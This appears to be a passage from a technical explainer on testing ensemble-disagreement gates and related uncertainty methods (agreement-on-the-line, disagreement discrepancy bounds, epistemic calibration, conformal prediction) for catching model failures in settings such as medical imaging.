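| Failure | Training that could make members disagree | Would distance reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input unlike the training data | Random functions, repulsion or CreDRO | Yes, if the features preserve the difference |
| Familiar parts in a misleading combination | Unlabelled examples of the combination | Not if the features encode only the misleading part |
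| Rare training cases become common | CreDRO | Often not, because similar cases are in the training data |
| Different outcome for an identical input | None | No |

No score computed from the input can reveal the last failure, and the same problem arises when a network discards information. If a shared network gives two different images the same features, each head on top of it produces the same output for both, however diverse the heads are. A robot whose predictor ignores motion is a less extreme case, because the model receives the evidence and different training could make it use that evidence.

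Suppose two patients have identical scans, but a blood test would show that only one has the disease. Random functions may make the members disagree about both patients, and a cautious gate may then defer both. An ensemble that receives only the scans cannot defer the sick patient and clear the healthy one. To separate them, the hospital has to add the blood test result to the model's inputs.

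## How can a disagreement gate be tested before anyone relies on it?

A gate can catch one kind of failure reliably and miss another completely, so a test should start with a list of the failures the gate is meant to catch. Each entry should describe a harmful mistake, not just a change in the data. For example, the list should include "the ensemble misses a tumour on a scan from the hospital's new scanner" rather than "the hospital installs a new scanner", because the ensemble may interpret the new scans correctly.

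Engineers should then check that the members' inputs contain evidence of each failure. They can train a small classifier to tell failures from ordinary cases using only those inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the system may need another sensor more than a better score. But a good result isn't enough, since on the slippery floor such a classifier found evidence that hardly affected the members' predictions.

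Next, engineers should choose the score and its threshold before the test, using separate data. If they try twenty thresholds on the test cases and report the best one, the result will overstate how well the gate works. They should also keep all images of one patient, or all frames of one drive, on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides make the test too easy. If they retrain the ensemble, they need to set the threshold again.

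People testing a disagreement gate should count its misses and false alarms separately for each type of failure. They should also compare the gate with a simple alternative that raises the same number of alarms.

| Failure | Test cases | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on scans from a new machine | Labelled scans from that machine | Confidence of the averaged prediction |
| Errors late in an imagined rollout | Rollouts replayed in the real environment or a simulator | Number of elapsed steps |
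| Changed physics | Pairs of runs that differ only in the floor | Gap between prediction and observation |
| Crafted inputs | Attacks aimed at the gate's own score | Confidence, attacked in the same way |
| Answers that exploit a reward model | Answers the optimiser chose, rated by people | Length of the answer |
| Errors that all members share | Unanimous answers, checked against an outside source | A random sample of the same size |

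The simple alternatives are worth testing alongside disagreement because they can do as well. In Khan and Šiljak's imagined rollouts, the number of elapsed steps did as well as disagreement.

A single overall catch rate can hide a type of failure that the gate almost always misses. Suppose a test contains 900 failures caused by blur and 100 caused by a misleading background, and the gate catches 95% of the blur failures and 2% of the background failures. It catches 86% of failures overall but gives almost no protection against misleading backgrounds.

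### How many failures a test needs

If a gate misses a share p of failures, the chance that it catches all of n independent failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the gate misses at most 1% of failures, testers need to run it on at least 299 failures and find that it misses none. With that many, a gate with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result. A test that allows one miss needs more failures.

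| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| More than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| More than 1% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring a perfect result will reject many good gates. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The larger test, with one miss allowed, would pass the 0.1% gate 92% of the time.

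The failures must also be independent. Three hundred frames from ten drives on a slippery floor are closer to ten independent failures than to 300. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel applies here too. With 30 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, each drive counts as about 1.9 independent frames, and the whole test as about 19.

Such a test requires a lot of labeling when failures are rare. If one input in 10,000 fails, engineers would have to label about three million inputs to find 299 failures. They can avoid most of this work by causing failures on purpose, for example in a simulator, or by collecting past incidents. The result then applies to failures like those, and natural failures may differ.

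Labelling only the inputs that raise an alarm doesn't show how many failures a gate misses, because the misses are among the inputs that raise no alarm. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs fail, and that the gate catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs. The 20 failures it misses are among about 950,000 inputs that raised no alarm, so reviewers would have to check roughly 47,500 of those to find one miss.

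For every million inputs, the same gate raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 80 are real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common failures are.

| Inputs that fail | Alarms per million inputs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 57,500 | 8,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,075 | 80 | 0.16% |

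For half the alarms to be real in the second case, the gate could raise a false alarm on only one in 12,500 ordinary inputs. The false alarm rate is easy to measure because, when failures are this rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the alarm rate on unlabelled inputs is a close estimate.

### Why a result on one failure doesn't carry over

Blur may make ensemble members disagree, but a misleading background can lead them all to the same answer, and a changed rule may not affect their predictions at all. A gate's success on blurred images is therefore weak evidence that it will work when backgrounds mislead or rules change.

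An alarm threshold set on familiar data can work badly on unfamiliar data. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested two alarms for unfamiliar data on a model that makes estimates from radio signals, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms in one radio environment. The alarm based on the network's internal activity flagged 59% of samples from an unfamiliar environment where the model's error had hardly changed. The alarm based on the inputs flagged 43% of harmless samples from another environment, but only 13% of samples on which the model did very badly. Neither alarm used ensemble disagreement, but a disagreement threshold set on familiar data could also raise too many false alarms and miss serious errors.

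A large change in the data isn't necessarily harmful. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a fault that removes a whole group of columns from a table but barely affects predictions, while a short delay in updating another column does serious damage. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that changes in tissue images didn't always make a model less accurate, and recommends monitoring the model's confidence as well as its inputs. Tests of a gate should therefore include harmless changes, because otherwise a gate that raises an alarm at every change would get a perfect score.

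### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new hospital or city often arrive late, if at all, but disagreement can still help estimate a model's average accuracy there.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, a network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data along a straight line, after a standard transformation of both percentages. They found that agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, then follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so engineers can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

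Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), and a and b come from the agreement line. On a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images, this predicts 88.6% on the new ones. The line fitted to the networks' true accuracies gives 87.9%.

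Where the line held, the predictions were within about two percentage points on average. It didn't hold for tissue slides from new hospitals or for wildlife photographs from new locations. In both cases the agreement between networks was also scattered, which engineers can take as a sign not to trust the estimate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later adapted the method to foundation models.

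In a larger comparison, the method's reliability varied widely with the shift. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, used ten methods to rank 1,444 trained models by their accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, without labels. Agreement had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on 20 datasets, a higher count than for any other method. The correlation was 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but −0.637 on the tissue slides and −0.530 on chest X-rays of a patient group that models tend to misread, so on both of these, models that agreed more with others tended to be less accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that methods fail on such groups because models have learned misleading cues and apply them with high confidence.

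Like good average calibration, even a perfect estimate of this kind applies only to a group of inputs. It can help a hospital decide whether to use the model, but not which scans to send to a radiologist. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) make averages more informative by adjusting confidence separately for each class, because a single adjustment can hide poor results on a rare disease. Their tool also estimates performance for individual images and pixels, but offers no guarantee for any single prediction.

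### Searching for the worst plausible disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic about one particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit on the error. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is

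disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data.

If the critic were always right, this would be exactly the increase in the model's error. Nobody has a critic that is always right, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the worst critic they can find has at least as large a discrepancy as the truth does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error on new data is then at most

error on familiar data + discrepancy + √((m + 4n) ln(1/δ) / (2mn)),

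where m and n are the numbers of familiar and new inputs. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on 5,000 familiar images, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of those and on 24% of 5,000 new ones. The discrepancy is 20 points. For 99% confidence the last term adds 4.8 points, so the limit is 29.8%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on eleven image datasets, mostly using critics that were linear functions of the original model's outputs. For models trained in ordinary ways, the limit held in 98.9% of cases. The most cautious of the four estimation methods they compared underestimated the error in 70% of cases, though it was closer to the true error on average than the limit was (off by 6.7 points, against 15.0). For models trained to make old and new data look alike, the limit held in only 75% of cases, because that training also hides the differences a critic would use.

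The assumption covers only changes in the inputs. If the rule linking inputs to correct answers changes while the inputs look the same as before, any critic's discrepancy is zero, so the limit stays close to the old error rate however wrong the model has become.

The limit also depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, two widely used training losses can lead the critic to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of input is 1.5 times as common in the new data as in the old. The critic should disagree with the model on that input, because this adds more disagreement on the new data than on the old. But one of the losses rewards giving some probability to all nine rival answers. The best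 critic under that loss gives the model's answer 40% and each rival 6.7%, so its top choice is still the model's answer.

Their replacement penalises only the probability q that the critic gives to the model's answer:

−log(1 − q).

The critic can now disagree by putting the remaining 60% on one rival class. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that perfect training with this loss always finds the largest discrepancy. With more than two classes, the proof seems to need an extra condition, because spreading the 60% evenly over the nine rivals gives the same loss but leaves the critic agreeing.

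In practice the new loss did better, finding the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. The resulting limits were more reliable, but at strict confidence levels they still failed more often than they should have.

The same search can also flag a group of inputs. In a test on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, Marchant and colleagues trained critics on small groups of patients and checked whether unusually high disagreement revealed a harmful shift. With ten patients per group, the new loss raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. With 50, detection was nearly perfect with either loss. A clinic could use this method to learn within days that its patients differ in a way that matters, but not to identify which patient's result is wrong.

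### Does the spread match the error?

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of the disagreement itself, called epistemic calibration. For a yes/no question, the test groups cases that receive the same set of probabilities from the members. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of "yes" outcomes equals the members' mean probability. Equivalently, the variance among the members must equal their average squared distance from that share, because this average is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the share.

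Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 on a group of 100 cases. The variance of these predictions is 0.01. If 70 outcomes are "yes", the predictions' average squared distance from the observed rate of 0.7 is also 0.01, and the group passes. If 90 are "yes", the average squared distance from 0.9 is 0.05, so the spread is much too small.

Hoarau's summary measure averages these gaps over groups of similar predictions. It uses squared distances, so a serious fault can look minor. If every member gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 but only 90% of the outcomes are "yes", errors are ten times as common as predicted, yet the measure is only 0.008.

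If an ensemble passes the test, a disagreement gate could use ordinary confidence instead and lose nothing. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. Two cases with a mean of 0.7 are equally likely to be "yes", however much the members disagree on either. An ensemble whose disagreement does pick out errors among equally confident answers will therefore fail the test. Epistemic calibration is a good check on whether the stated uncertainty can be taken literally, but it's the wrong target for engineers who want disagreement as a second signal.

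The evidence so far is limited to simple yes/no tasks with no shift in the data, such as telling one category of CIFAR-10 photograph from the other nine. Dropout and a close relative were among the best calibrated methods on those photographs. Larger ensembles are also hard to test this way because splitting each member's probabilities into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations for five members, and most of those would contain no cases.

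### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is attractive for safety because its guarantee holds even if the model is poor. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Engineers choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input, and compute it for the correct answers on held-out cases. For a 90% guarantee with 999 cases, they use the 900th smallest score as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold. On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer.

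The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out cases and the new case would not change the probabilities. Under that condition, it holds for any score, including a useless one. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a method can have perfect average coverage and still rank uncertainty arbitrarily. Similarly, a gate that assigned each input a random number and raised an alarm on the top 5% would meet a 5% limit on false alarms exactly, but would miss 95% of failures.

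The coverage guarantee also holds only on average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe a population in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage could average just over 90% even if it were 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. In their experiment on skin conditions, the prediction sets covered harmless moles too often and melanoma too rarely. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly points out that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering familiar cases and failing on kinds of input absent from the training data.

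Some developers accept a prediction when the prediction set contains a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues use a yes/no task with 90% coverage to show why the coverage guarantee doesn't support this.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 80% | 0% |
| One answer, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |
| Error rate among single answers | 11% | 100% |

Both systems meet the guarantee. For a gate, Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend choosing a confidence threshold so that the accuracy of accepted answers exceeds a target with high probability. This requires enough labelled cases above the threshold, and those cases must resemble the ones the gate will be used on.

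Neither guarantee holds under arbitrary shifts in the data. In an experiment by Mehrtens and colleagues, conformal sets for tissue slides from new hospitals contained the correct diagnosis less often than the target rate. Changing only how common each diagnosis was also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored it, but only for those hospitals.

The size of a drop in coverage is hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks that went through the Covid-19 pandemic. With a 90% target, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for changed inputs detected the shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no correlation with the drop in coverage. On the worst tasks, the model's predictions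 became more certain, so a gate based on confidence would have let more of them through.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. This distance depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs, so unlabelled inputs can't show that it is small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) aims to estimate and reduce the loss of coverage using unlabelled data, but any such estimate needs assumptions about how the data changed.

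### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards bodies have started to address uncertainty estimates. The German standards institute DIN has a project entry, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, for an international specification that began in August 2024 under a joint working group on functional safety and AI. The specification is still being developed. A proposal at the British standards body BSI, apparently for the same document, outlines a chapter of requirements alongside terminology and example uses.

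*CoDANN II*, a report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, includes unfamiliar inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates in its safety assessment of neural networks. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on guidance for trustworthy AI, with a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). These proposals and guidance do not establish a pass mark for disagreement gates, so for now a team that builds a gate has to choose its own limit on misses for each failure and justify it to whoever bears the risk.
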